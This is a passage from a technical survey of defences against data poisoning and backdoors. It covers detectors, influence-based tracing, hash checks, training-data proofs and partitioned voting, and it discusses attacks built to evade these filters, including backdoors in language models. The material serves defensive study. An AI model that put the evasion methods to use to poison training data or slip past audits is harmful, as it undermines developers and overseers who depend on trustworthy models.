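Suppose each image is represented by only two numbers, and ten images have the label 1. Eight are genuine 1s and lie around the origin, at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The other two are 7s with a white square, and both lie at (5, 5). The average of all ten is (1, 1), and the images vary most along the diagonal, so v is (0.71, 0.71).

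| Image | Representation | After subtracting the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 7s with a square | (5, 5) | (4, 4) | 32 |
| Genuine 1 | (−1, −1) | (−2, −2) | 8 |
| Genuine 1 | (−1, 0) | (−2, −1) | 4.5 |
| Genuine 1 | (1, −1) | (0, −2) | 2 |
| Genuine 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The remaining genuine images score 4.5 or less. Distance from the average would work equally well in this example, but a real representation has many more dimensions, and the ordinary differences between images add up over all of them. The score counts only differences along the direction in which the polluted samples stand out. When Tran and colleagues ranked images by the length of their representations instead, the clean and polluted images overlapped considerably. Applying the method directly to pixels didn't work either.

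The method depends on v pointing towards the polluted samples. These samples add ε(1 − ε)·Δ² to the variance in their direction, where ε is their share of the class and Δ is the distance between the two groups' averages. In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 50 = 8, while the genuine 1s have a variance of only 0.75 in any direction. If the polluted share were 1%, the addition would be 0.5. An ordinary difference between 1s, such as their slant, could then easily produce more variance, in which case unusual but genuine digits would get the highest scores.

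Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups if

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction. The required distance is about 8σ when 10% of the class is polluted, 24σ at 1% and 77σ at 0.1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work at shorter distances.

Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark, to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 clean images. In their main results, the filter missed at most 57 of the 250 and at most 7 of the 500. After retraining, the mark's success rate was less than one percentage point higher than on a network trained on clean data.

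The method needs an upper limit on the number of polluted samples, and removes one and a half times that number from every class. With a limit of 250, it discards 3,750 CIFAR-10 images, so even if it catches all the polluted ones, its precision is below 7%. It would discard just as many from an unpolluted dataset, so it can clean a training set but can't show that an attack took place.

### Activation clustering

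In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reason that a network can give the same answer in response to different features. It classifies a genuine 1 as a 1 because of the strokes, and a 7 with a white square as a 1 because of the square, so the two images should activate different neurons.

Chen and colleagues record the last hidden layer's activations for every training sample and compress them to ten numbers per sample. For each label, they then split the samples into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres so that the samples lie as close as possible to the nearer one. K-means always produces two groups, even from clean data, so the auditor still has to decide whether one of them is polluted. The paper offers three tests:

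- Retrain the network without the suspicious group and use it to classify that group. Genuine 1s will mostly come out as 1s, whereas 7s with a square will mostly come out as 7s. This was the most reliable test, but it takes another training run.
- Compare the sizes of the groups. Clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30, while polluted MNIST classes split 85 to 15, which matched the share of polluted samples.
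- Measure how clearly the two groups separate. Two of the ten polluted classes scored about as low as clean ones.

With 10% of each MNIST class polluted, the clustering put 99.97% of the images in the right group, compared with 58.6% when Chen and colleagues clustered the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews. In the reviews, the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of the text. It was among the most prominent words in the polluted group, so an auditor could have noticed it there without searching for it.

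These doses were large, between 10% and 33% of a class, and much smaller ones would be hard to find this way. Separating the polluted samples from the clean ones reduces the average squared distance to the centres by ε(1 − ε)·Δ², the same quantity that spectral signatures depend on. When ε is tiny, k-means can reduce that distance more by splitting the clean samples along some ordinary difference.

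Both methods should suit the relabelled 9s, which make up 21% of the MNIST images labelled 1 and probably lie far from the genuine 1s, but only if the auditor groups the images by their given labels. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, as printed, groups them by the network's predictions. If the network still classifies most of the relabelled 9s as 9s, the algorithm would group those images with the genuine 9s.

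### When the attacker expects the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five common filters against an attacker who knows about them. The filters removed samples that had a high loss, were far from their nearest neighbours or from the centre of their class, or deviated from the main directions of the data. The filters stopped every older attack the researchers tried, none of which took them into account.

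The new attacks got past them. With only 3% polluted data, they raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on the Enron collection of spam and legitimate emails, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. Koh and colleagues conclude that if the attacker coordinates all the polluted samples, none of them has to look unusual or have a high loss. They also found that stronger regularisation, which limits how much any one sample can affect the model, can make an attack more damaging.

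The attacker in these tests had unusual advantages, including access to the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. The models were linear classifiers, which are much simpler than neural networks, and the attacks aimed to reduce overall accuracy. A developer with trusted test data would notice if a spam filter misclassified a quarter of emails, but would still have to find the cause.

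Later work questioned whether backdoor samples have to be separate from clean ones in a neural network's representation. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, found this separation in a wide range of known attacks, but also built effective attacks that suppress it without controlling the training. *FLARE* (2024) compares polluted and clean images layer by layer. For one version of the patch attack BadNets, the two groups separate in early and middle layers but less in deeper ones. For an all-classes version of WaNet, which bends images slightly, they hardly separate at most layers. However, these comparisons use two-dimensional plots, and groups that overlap in a plot may still be separable in the full representation.

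In Han and colleagues' tests, how well activation clustering worked depended heavily on the attack. It reduced the success rate of Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor, from 91% to 4%, but had almost no effect on three versions of Wicked Oddities, another clean-label attack, which still succeeded between 89% and 94% of the time. Each attack had altered 10% of one class.

Defenders have responded by improving their estimate of what is normal. SPECTRE (2021) estimates a class's average and spread in a way that a minority of outliers can't easily distort, then rescales the data so that ordinary variation is about equal in every direction. FLARE's detector combines unusual activations from all the layers instead of relying on one. Other methods use some samples already known to be clean or polluted.

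### Starting from verified samples

SCR, Yang and colleagues' detector, uses 30 verified clean images per class. It subtracts ordinary variation from each sample before looking for a shared pattern.

1. Train a network on the untrusted data and record the representation h of every sample and every verified image.
2. For each sample, find the weighted average of the verified images in its class that comes closest to h. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one.
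3. Subtract this average from h. What remains, the residual, is whatever the clean images can't account for.
4. In each class, estimate whether a group of residuals is shifted in the same direction. Flag the class if its shift exceeds the median of all classes by more than ten times the median absolute deviation.
5. In the flagged classes, measure how far each residual extends in the shared direction, and flag the samples that extend further than the verified images would lead one to expect.

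A large residual alone isn't enough to flag a sample, because a genuine 1 in an odd style may also differ from all 30 verified 1s. When Yang and colleagues ranked samples by residual size alone, average recall on CIFAR-10 dropped from almost 100% to 70%.

The table shows SCR and three of the eight detectors it was compared with. The results are averages over 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet. SPECTRE had an advantage because it was given the attacked class and the number of polluted samples.

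| Detector | CIFAR-10: recall / false positive rate | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion Training | 80% / 2.8% | 62% / 1.3% | 87% / 1.2% |
| SPECTRE | 86% / 3.1% | 66% / 0.6% | 66% / 0.3% |
| FLARE | 41% / 10.3% | 53% / 1.1% | 33% / 0.3% |
| SCR | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |

SCR found at least 98% of the polluted samples in every test, including samples from an attack that Qi and colleagues designed to avoid separation. It flagged no classes in the three clean datasets. Step 4 is essential because the false positive rates were between 47% and 63% without it.

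SCR's false positive rates are low, but the errors are concentrated because SCR removes samples only from flagged classes and the attacks had a single target class. If the rates refer to the whole training set, as they appear to, 2.0% of CIFAR-10 is nearly 1,000 clean images, or about a fifth of one class. On CIFAR-100, 0.4% is about 200 images from a class of only 500. After retraining, accuracy on the attacked class was two to four percentage points lower than if SCR had removed exactly the polluted samples.

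In every test, polluted samples made up at least about 9% of the images with the target label, so the results don't show how SCR would handle a much smaller share. Thirty verified images per class is 6,000 images for Tiny-ImageNet. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several target classes to future work.

SAGE, Han and colleagues' own detector, needs fewer verified samples, but some of them have to be polluted. The standard set for CIFAR-10 consists of two clean images from each class and two polluted ones. Han and colleagues measure similarity with a network trained on CIFAR-100, so the polluted data can't influence the representation. For each training image, the detector calculates

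Σ exp(τ·s_j)·g_j / Σ exp(τ·s_j),

where s_j is the image's similarity to verified image j, and g_j is 1 if that image is polluted and 0 if it is clean. The constant τ determines how much the most similar images dominate. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the detector removes the image if it is at least 0.5. Since there are ten times as many clean references as polluted ones, an image has to be clearly more similar to the polluted ones.

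On the three attacks aimed at a single picture, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 polluted images on average, far more than Deep k-NN. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean. After the removal, the attacks succeeded in at most 5% of runs, although some of these runs also show the unexplained loss of accuracy. Choosing the clean references at random, instead of two per class, increased the number of clean images removed to about 1,500 to 2,200.

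SAGE was less effective in other tests. On Tiny-ImageNet, it found 126 of 250 polluted images. The attack succeeded in two of 20 runs instead of six, but this difference could be due to chance. With SAGE, four clean-label backdoors that had worked about 90% of the time still worked 13% to 46% of the time. FLARE reduced their success rates to 10% or less but removed so much data that the model's accuracy fell to around 50%.

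Finding the two polluted references may be the hardest part. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the polluted images that had faint changes and correct labels. If 1% of a training set is polluted, a perfect inspector would have to check about 200 random images to find two polluted ones, and an inspector who misses 86% would have to check about 1,400. SAGE therefore makes most sense after an incident, when an investigation has already identified a few polluted samples. An attacker could undermine the method by making the polluted samples dissimilar to one another, but Han and colleagues did not test this.

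### Vulnerable code without a trigger

Representation-based detectors do badly when polluted samples share no trigger. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) fine-tuned three small models to write Python code from a description. In the polluted samples, the code does what the description asks but contains a security flaw that nothing in the description hints at. Up to 20% of the roughly 1,200 training samples were polluted.

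Improta reports the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The table gives each method's best score, always with 20% of the data polluted, and its false alarms on clean data.

| Method | Best F1 score | Clean samples flagged when nothing is polluted |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 0.34 | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 0.40 | 1% to 61%, depending on model and settings |
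| Static analysis | 0.70 | 8% |

When 20% of the samples are polluted, flagging every sample would give an F1 score of 0.33. Spectral signatures were therefore hardly better than no detector, and activation clustering was only a little better.

Spectral signatures might have worked better if Improta had used a representation that included the code. Improta took the representation from the encoder, the part of the model that processes the description. The attack changes only the code, so the encoder receives the same input whether or not a sample is polluted.

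Static analysis scans code for known unsafe patterns and needs no trained model. At 20% pollution, it found 149 of 240 polluted samples and wrongly flagged 38 clean ones. At 5%, it found 35 of 60 and wrongly flagged 80. It did better than the other methods because it looks for the harm itself, but this requires rules that describe the harm. Rules for false medical claims or political bias in ordinary text would be much harder to write.

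Researchers are still working on the statistical methods for attacks that do use triggers. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that such attacks on code models always succeeded, even with 1% of the data polluted. Improta's results may not carry over to large commercial code generators because the dataset and models are small.

### 250 documents among 100 million

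False alarms are a much bigger problem with web-scale text. Suppose a pretraining set has 100 million documents, of which 250 are polluted, the number that was enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' study. A detector with a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would find about 248 of them. It would also flag about 100,000 clean documents, so only roughly 0.25% of the flagged documents would be polluted.

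| False positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 0.025% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.25% |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 20% |
| 0.0001% | 100 | 71% |

Checking 100,000 documents at one minute each would take a person about ten months of full-time work. The detector would flag almost the same number of documents without an attack, so nobody could tell from the number of flags whether the data had been polluted.

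A developer who only wants a safe model could delete everything the detector flags. This would remove only 0.1% of the text, and the two or three remaining polluted documents would probably do nothing, since Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100. By that measure, even a recall of 60% would stop an attack with 250 documents, because it would leave only 100. The attacker could add more, but would need about 625 documents for 250 to remain after filtering at a recall of 60%, and 25,000 at 99%. A filter with poor precision can therefore still force an attacker to add many more documents, unless the attacker learns what kind of document gets through.

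No detector described here has come close to this performance on such a small polluted share. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SCR all compare samples that have the same label, and web text has no such labels. They also need a model trained on the suspect data, which takes a lot of compute at this scale. With 250 polluted documents among 100 million, Tran and colleagues' guarantee would require the averages of the polluted and clean documents to be about 1,550σ apart. SAGE would need two known polluted documents, and finding them by random inspection would mean reading about 800,000 documents.

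The polluted documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs contained long stretches of random tokens, which a loss filter might well catch. Fluent text with false statements would be harder to filter because it would not contain such stretches. An auditor has far fewer documents to search if they have a specific wrong answer to trace back to the data, or records that show which documents came from the same source.

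## Can a wrong answer be traced to the training samples that caused it?

An auditor can try to trace a wrong answer to the training samples that caused it by using data attribution, which estimates how much each sample contributed to a given output.

### Why looks are a weak guide

Pei and colleagues traced their misclassified 9s by searching for the training images that looked most like them. This search ignores labels and is a weak way to find clean-label samples. It can also miss the samples behind a backdoor. Suppose an attacker puts a white square on training images of 3s and 5s, and the model then classifies a 7 with the square as a 1. The search would return clean 7s, which look most like that image, and miss the altered 3s and 5s.

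Training samples can harm a prediction even without an attack. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) gives the example of a simple classifier that learns to tell 1s from 7s. For a test image of a 7, many of the training 7s were harmful, meaning the model would have been more confident of the right answer without them. Comparing pixels alone would have counted all of them as helpful.

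### Influence functions

The direct way to measure a sample's effect is to remove it, train again and see what changes. For MNIST, that would take 60,000 training runs. Koh and Liang estimate the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics. They calculate how the trained weights would shift if one sample counted very slightly more or less, then extrapolate to removing it completely:

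change in loss on the test input ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(z_test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

Here z is the training sample, n is the number of training samples, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse amplifies weight changes that barely raise the loss on the other training samples. A change that makes the model respond to a white square is one example, because almost no clean image has one.

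To trace a wrong answer, the auditor uses that answer as the test input's label. A positive result means that removing the training sample would make the model less confident of the wrong answer, so the sample supports that answer. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the technique to text models, uses the same sign convention.

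Inverting the Hessian would take the most computation. A network with p weights has a Hessian with p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. For a network with a million weights, that is 10¹² entries and 10¹⁸ operations. Koh and Liang avoid writing out the Hessian by approximating the product H⁻¹·∇L(z_test) through a series of smaller calculations, each taking about as much computation as a gradient. They do this only once per wrong answer, then combine the result with each training sample's gradient.

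They checked the estimates on a simple classifier of the ten MNIST digits. For one misclassified test image, they took the 500 training images with the strongest estimated influence and removed each one separately, retraining the classifier each time. The actual changes in loss closely matched the estimates. However, the theory assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, and neither is generally true of deep networks.

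### Tracing through saved checkpoints

TracIn, a method by Pruthi and colleagues, needs no Hessian. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, describe how it follows the training process instead. Each training step on a sample moves the weights in the direction that lowers that sample's loss. If the same direction also lowers the loss of the wrong answer, the step has made the wrong answer more likely. One version of TracIn measures this on checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, and adds up the results:

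score = Σ (η_t / b) · ∇L(z; θ_t) · ∇L(z_test; θ_t),

where θ_t are the weights at checkpoint t, η_t is the learning rate and b is the batch size.

In an invented example, a model has only two weights, one for strokes typical of a 7 and one for a white square in the corner. It classifies a 7 with a square as a 1. The gradient for this wrong answer is (3, 4) at an early checkpoint and (0.3, 0.4) at a late one, when the model is confident in the wrong answer. The learning rate is 0.1 and the batch size is one. The Hessian's diagonal entries are 10 for the stroke weight and 1 for the square weight, and its other entries are zero.

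| Training sample | Early gradient | Late gradient | Influence function | Checkpoint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with a square, labelled 1 | (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.17 | 2.5 |
| Sloppy 1 that looks like a 7, labelled 1 | (10, 0) | (8, 0) | 0.24 | 3.2 |
| Ordinary 7, labelled 7 | (−5, 0) | (−1, 0) | −0.03 | −1.5 |

For the polluted sample, the checkpoint score is 0.1·(3·3 + 4·4) + 0.1·(0.3·0.3 + 0.4·0.4), or about 2.5. The influence function uses only the late gradients, which gives 0.3·0.3/10 + 0.4·0.4/1, or about 0.17. (The table leaves out the factor 1/n, which is the same for every sample.)

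Both methods correctly show that the ordinary 7 counts against the wrong answer. But both rank the sloppy 1, which has no square, above the polluted sample. The sloppy 1 is hard for the model to classify, so its loss and gradient stay large.

### Correcting for low loss

Hammoudeh and Lowd found the same bias in real networks. They trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes, using 10,000 photographs, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". A network trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while one trained with them always answered "airplane", so the added zeros were clearly responsible. Yet none of the four existing methods they tried consistently ranked zeros among the five most influential training images, and influence functions put frogs at the top. The networks had learned the zeros so easily that the loss on them was usually several orders of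 magnitude lower than on the photographs.

Their correction, renormalisation, divides every gradient by its length, so only its direction affects the score. In the invented example, the checkpoint scores become 0.20 for the polluted sample, 0.12 for the sloppy 1 and −0.12 for the ordinary 7. With this correction, the five top-ranked images in the experiment with the zeros were consistently zeros.

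Hammoudeh and Lowd then tested the corrected checkpoint score on four published attacks. They started from one input that the attack had caused the model to misclassify. They removed the training samples with unusually high scores and retrained, repeating this until the model no longer gave the attacker's answer. The precision figures are estimates from their averages.

| Attack | Polluted samples | Recall | Clean samples removed | Precision |
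|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at the start of a spoken digit | 30 per digit | 98% | 0.07% | 93% or more |
| Altered pixels or faint noise in photographs | 150 of 10,000 | 88% | 0.50% | about 73% |
| Reworded text in a sentiment classifier | 50 of 67,400 | 99.6% | 0.02% | about 80% |
| Clean-label photographs | 50 of 25,000 | 65% | 0.02% | about 87% |

The attack's success on the chosen input always fell to zero because the procedure continues until it does, so the effect on other inputs is better evidence that the procedure works. For spoken digits, the backdoor's overall success rate fell from 100% to 4.7%, although the researchers had traced only one misclassified recording.

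A clean-label attack designed to get low scores made the polluted samples only slightly harder to rank. For three of the four pairs of classes, however, the procedure removed less than 40% of these samples before the chosen image was classified correctly, so an auditor who stopped at that point would leave most of them in the training set.

### Unlearning groups of samples

When a model learns the same backdoor from 250 samples, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, because the model still learns it from the other 249. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) therefore tests whole groups of samples. The method needs the model, its training data and one misclassified input.

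1. For each training sample, calculate the gradient that would push the model towards having no opinion about it, with equal probability for every class. Only the last layer's weights are used.
2. Split the samples into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. Make the model unlearn one cluster. This means briefly fine-tuning it to have no opinion on those samples while keeping its answers on the rest.
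4. If the model is still at least as confident of the wrong answer, clear that cluster. Otherwise, test the other one.
5. Split the remaining samples again and repeat until no further cluster can be cleared. Flag what is left.

The difference in step 4 can be very large. In a patch attack on CIFAR-10, the average loss for the wrong answer was 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91%. The loss was 0.02 (about 98%) after the model had unlearned a clean cluster, and 6.91 (about 0.1%) after it had unlearned a polluted cluster.

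| Attack | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch (CIFAR-10, ImageNet) | 98.9–99.1% | 99.1–99.5% |
| Trojan, an optimised patch (faces) | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Real eyeglasses as the trigger (faces) | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Bullseye Polytope, clean-label (CIFAR-10, ImageNet) | 96.8–97.4% | 98.4–99.3% |
| Witches' Brew, clean-label (CIFAR-10, ImageNet) | 96.8–97.9% | 99.1–99.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor (malware) | 98.2% | 99.2% |

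Spectral signatures, by comparison, found 15% of the polluted malware samples with a precision of 2%. The samples that Shan and colleagues' method missed seem to have been mostly harmless. Leaving them out of the training set lowered the eyeglasses attack's success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for leaving out the same number of randomly chosen polluted samples.

Attackers who knew about the method could do little against it. Their most effective countermeasure was to add extra samples that filled the gap between the clean and polluted clusters. In the Trojan attack, this lowered precision from 99.8% to 94.1%, a bigger drop than the "less than 4%" that Shan and colleagues give in their overview, but it also reduced the attack's success rate to 21%.

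The method looks poorly suited to the relabelled 9s in Pei and colleagues' experiment, a kind of attack that Shan and colleagues did not test. The gradient in step 1 depends on the image but not on its given label, so two similar 9s would end up in the same cluster even if only one were labelled 1, unless the network had memorised the labels. Influence functions and TracIn do use the label. For a 9 misread as a 1, they should give positive scores to similar 9s labelled 1 and negative scores to those labelled 9.

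Since clean networks make mistakes too, Shan and colleagues also check whether polluted data caused the wrong answer. If unlearning either cluster disturbs the wrong answer, they conclude that polluted data didn't cause it. They tested this check on five datasets, using adversarial examples from four kinds of attack and ordinary errors, 100 of each per dataset, and never wrongly attributed an error to polluted data. They warn, however, that an attacker might construct a misclassified input that casts suspicion on an innocent data supplier, so a person should confirm any accusation.

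Later research has extended this approach to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on data they keep to themselves. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to identify the malicious participants.

### Are influence estimates reliable in deep networks?

Shan and colleagues considered influence functions before developing their own method. On the CIFAR-10 patch attack, both recall and precision were below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics cards. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that the formula is accurate only for small changes to the weights, and removing a large group of samples can change them a lot. Adding a second-order term improved the estimates,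 but they report this for linear models, which are much simpler than deep networks.

Koh and Liang reply that the estimates can still be informative when their assumptions fail. Hammoudeh and Lowd blame much of the poor performance on the bias towards high-loss samples, which they can correct. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, instead measure how influence changes when the auditor alters the misclassified input. They give the image a random label, blur, recolour or rotate it, and recalculate every training sample's influence. After many alterations, they flag the samples whose influence dropped sharply nearly every time. Clean samples show no such consistent drop.

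The table compares Δ-Influence with two recent ways of estimating influence, EK-FAC and TRAK. Δ-Influence itself uses EK-FAC for its calculations. Each cell gives recall, then precision. The frequency attack hides a faint pattern across the whole image.

| Attack and dataset | EK-FAC | TRAK | Δ-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 2.9% | 71% / 1.4% | 100% / 13.3% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 17% / 0.8% | 50% / 1.0% | 19% / 3.3% |
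| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 67% / 2.8% | 94% / 1.9% | 99% / 17.6% |
| Frequency, CIFAR-100 | 97% / 0.9% | 97% / 0.5% | 100% / 2.9% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-100 | 47% / 0.4% | 48% / 0.2% | 62% / 2.1% |
| BadNets, CIFAR-100 | 70% / 3.2% | 100% / 1.4% | 97% / 37.3% |

These results support the objection for the plain estimates. In the CIFAR-10 test of Witches' Brew, 1% of the images were polluted, so random selection would have had a precision of 1%. Neither EK-FAC nor TRAK did better than that. Δ-Influence did, but most of the images it flagged were still clean. For the frequency attack on CIFAR-10, it flagged about 3,800 images to find 500 polluted ones.

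That may be good enough for repairing a model, but it is nowhere near good enough for accusing a data supplier. Retraining without the flagged images hardly affected accuracy and brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six tests, compared with three for EK-FAC. Li and colleagues did not test Shan and colleagues' method, so it is unclear whether its much higher precision would hold under the same conditions.

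Li and colleagues also argue that recall can be misleading. In the CIFAR-10 test of Witches' Brew, Δ-Influence found only 97 of the 500 polluted images, yet removing everything it flagged stopped the attack. Removing the other 403 polluted images did not. This suggests that a few samples caused most of the attack's effect, but the flagged set also contained over 2,800 clean images, and removing so many might itself have weakened the attack. Removing only the 97 polluted images would have shown whether that was enough to stop it.

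Tracing can be more precise when it starts from several misclassified images. On Imagenette, with 10% of the training images polluted by a patch attack, precision rose from 49% with one misclassified image to 67% with five. Using ten gave almost the same result as five. A tool that generates many examples of the same fault could therefore help an auditor trace it.

### Language models

The simplest approach for a language model is to search the training text for the words of the wrong answer. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its OLMo models, finds long word-for-word matches between an answer and the training data. The search is possible because the institute publishes that data.

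A match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that it caused the answer. The model may have learned the same claim from hundreds of other pages that word it differently, so deleting the matching page might change nothing. The lack of a match doesn't rule out pollution either. In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, the backdoor made models produce random tokens, so the output would rarely match any one document. Searching for the trigger would find all 250 polluted documents, but the auditor would have to know which part of the prompt to search for. Text matching works best for a backdoor with a fixed response, such as the kidnapping sentence that BAIT recovered.

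Gradient methods come closer to measuring cause, because they estimate how training on a document changed the probability of the answer. Hammoudeh and Lowd's test on text used a language model with 125 million parameters that only classified sentiment and did not write answers.

The computation required is a serious obstacle for pretraining data. If a model sees each document about once, calculating every document's gradient at a single checkpoint takes roughly as much computation as the whole pretraining run, and ten checkpoints would take ten times as much. A fine-tuning set with a few thousand samples is far more manageable. For pretraining data, an auditor could use text search to shortlist documents and calculate gradients only for those, but the search would miss polluted documents that share no wording with the answer.

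Retraining without the suspected documents remains the most convincing test, but a large model is usually too expensive to retrain for every suspicion.

### The bad output has to come first

All of these methods start from an output already known to be wrong. Hammoudeh and Lowd relax this requirement somewhat by searching a collection of inputs for likely targets of an attack. They calculate the influence of the training samples on each input and look for inputs on which an unusual number of samples have extreme influence. They estimate that this ranked the real target first about three times out of four in the clean-label image attack.

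The target still has to be in the collection. If the attack targets one particular handwritten 9, the auditor must have included that 9, and if the attack is a backdoor, the collection must contain an input with the trigger. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that the search may fail if there are very few polluted samples, or so many (10% of the data, for example) that they no longer stand out.

The image experiments by Hammoudeh and Lowd, Shan and colleagues, and Li and colleagues always started from an input that the attack was meant to affect. An auditor who doesn't know the attack has to find such an input first. An input generated by a search may only approximate the real trigger, and these experiments don't show how well tracing would work from an approximate trigger.

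## What can data records and certified training guarantee?

Some defences work without recognising polluted samples. Records of a dataset can show whether its files have changed, or which data a developer used. Certified training limits how far a given number of polluted samples can change a model's answer.

### Hash checks

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. The common function SHA-256 produces a hash of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, the slightest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given hash. The maintainer of an image dataset can therefore publish a hash next to each image's web address. Anyone who downloads the image later recalculates its hash and discards the image if the hashes differ.

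Publishing a hash of each picture stops an attacker who buys an expired domain and swaps the pictures, but only if people check their downloads against the hashes. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already came with hashes. Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found that only one of the six could check the hashes. They added an optional check to img2dataset, the tool behind 75% of the download requests that reached the domains they had bought.

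Hashes also can't distinguish an attack from a harmless change, such as a website resizing its pictures. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 download of Conceptual Captions 3M with one from 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online. Perceptual hashes, which are designed to stay the same when a picture changes slightly, would keep most of these. But an attacker can make a polluted image that has the same perceptual hash as the original.

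A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the maintainer indexed, and that file may already have been polluted. Someone who breaks into the maintainer's systems could also replace the hashes. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of all addresses, captions and hashes, so that users can check that they received the same list as everyone else. The log would expose a maintainer who gave one user a different list, but it would not reveal pollution that everyone received.

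Wikipedia changes constantly, so hashes of an old version are little help. Carlini and colleagues propose delaying each snapshot's release and applying the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. By their figures, moderators revert 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would leave a fifth as much vandalism in the snapshot as a five-minute delay. For Common Crawl, which has neither a trusted original nor moderators, they can only suggest accepting material that appears on many separate websites. That would make an attack more expensive, but it would also exclude much honest text that appears in only one place.

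### Proofs of training data

A hash identifies a dataset, but a developer could publish a clean dataset and train on something else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way for an auditor to check which data was used. The developer hands over the training data, code, settings and checkpoints. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the auditor relies on checks that take less.

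1. Before training, the developer hashes every sample d1 to dn and combines the results into a single number:

   seed = H(H(d1), H(d2), …, H(dn), r).

H is the hash function, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer may choose. The seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one sample would change the whole order, so it is very hard to invent a different dataset afterwards that fits the finished weights.
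2. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint has memorised the data that supposedly came just before it. A model's loss on text it has just trained on is temporarily lower than on similar text it has never seen. Testing 1% of the samples is enough to see this.
3. The auditor measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and looks for unusual jumps.
4. The auditor repeats any suspicious stretch of training from one checkpoint to the next and compares the weights, allowing for small differences caused by the hardware.

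The new checks in steps 1 and 2 take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training run. Repeating parts of the training takes additional computation.

Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained in 18 stretches of about 490 million tokens each. The checks detected a record spliced from two training runs and one with invented checkpoints. They also identified stretches in which the developer had secretly skipped some of the declared data.

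Undeclared extra data is harder to find, and it is what matters for pollution. The memorisation test doesn't help because the auditor doesn't know which text to test. When Choi and colleagues added 5% undeclared computer code to one stretch, the weights moved noticeably further than usual, and repeating the stretch confirmed the difference. A backdoor can need far less data. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study contained about 420,000 tokens, less than 0.1% of one stretch and few enough to fit into a single batch of this GPT-2 run. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet find small additions or inserted backdoors. It also misses small direct edits to the weights.

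The method offers even less protection against outsiders who pollute an honest developer's data, because the developer's record is truthful and passes every check. The proof still helps an auditor, since filtering and tracing are of little use on a dataset that the developer didn't train on.

The method still requires the developer to reveal confidential data, code and weights. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts, because nobody knows the data in advance.

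### Voting among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a way of training that gives a guarantee whatever the polluted samples look like.

1. Calculate a hash of every training sample and use it to put the sample into one of k separate parts. This hash can be very simple. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.
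2. Train one model on each part, with fixed random seeds, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. Run all k models on an input and return the most common answer. If two answers tie, return the one with the lower class number.

The part a sample goes into depends only on the sample itself. Adding a polluted sample therefore changes one part, which changes one model and at most one vote.

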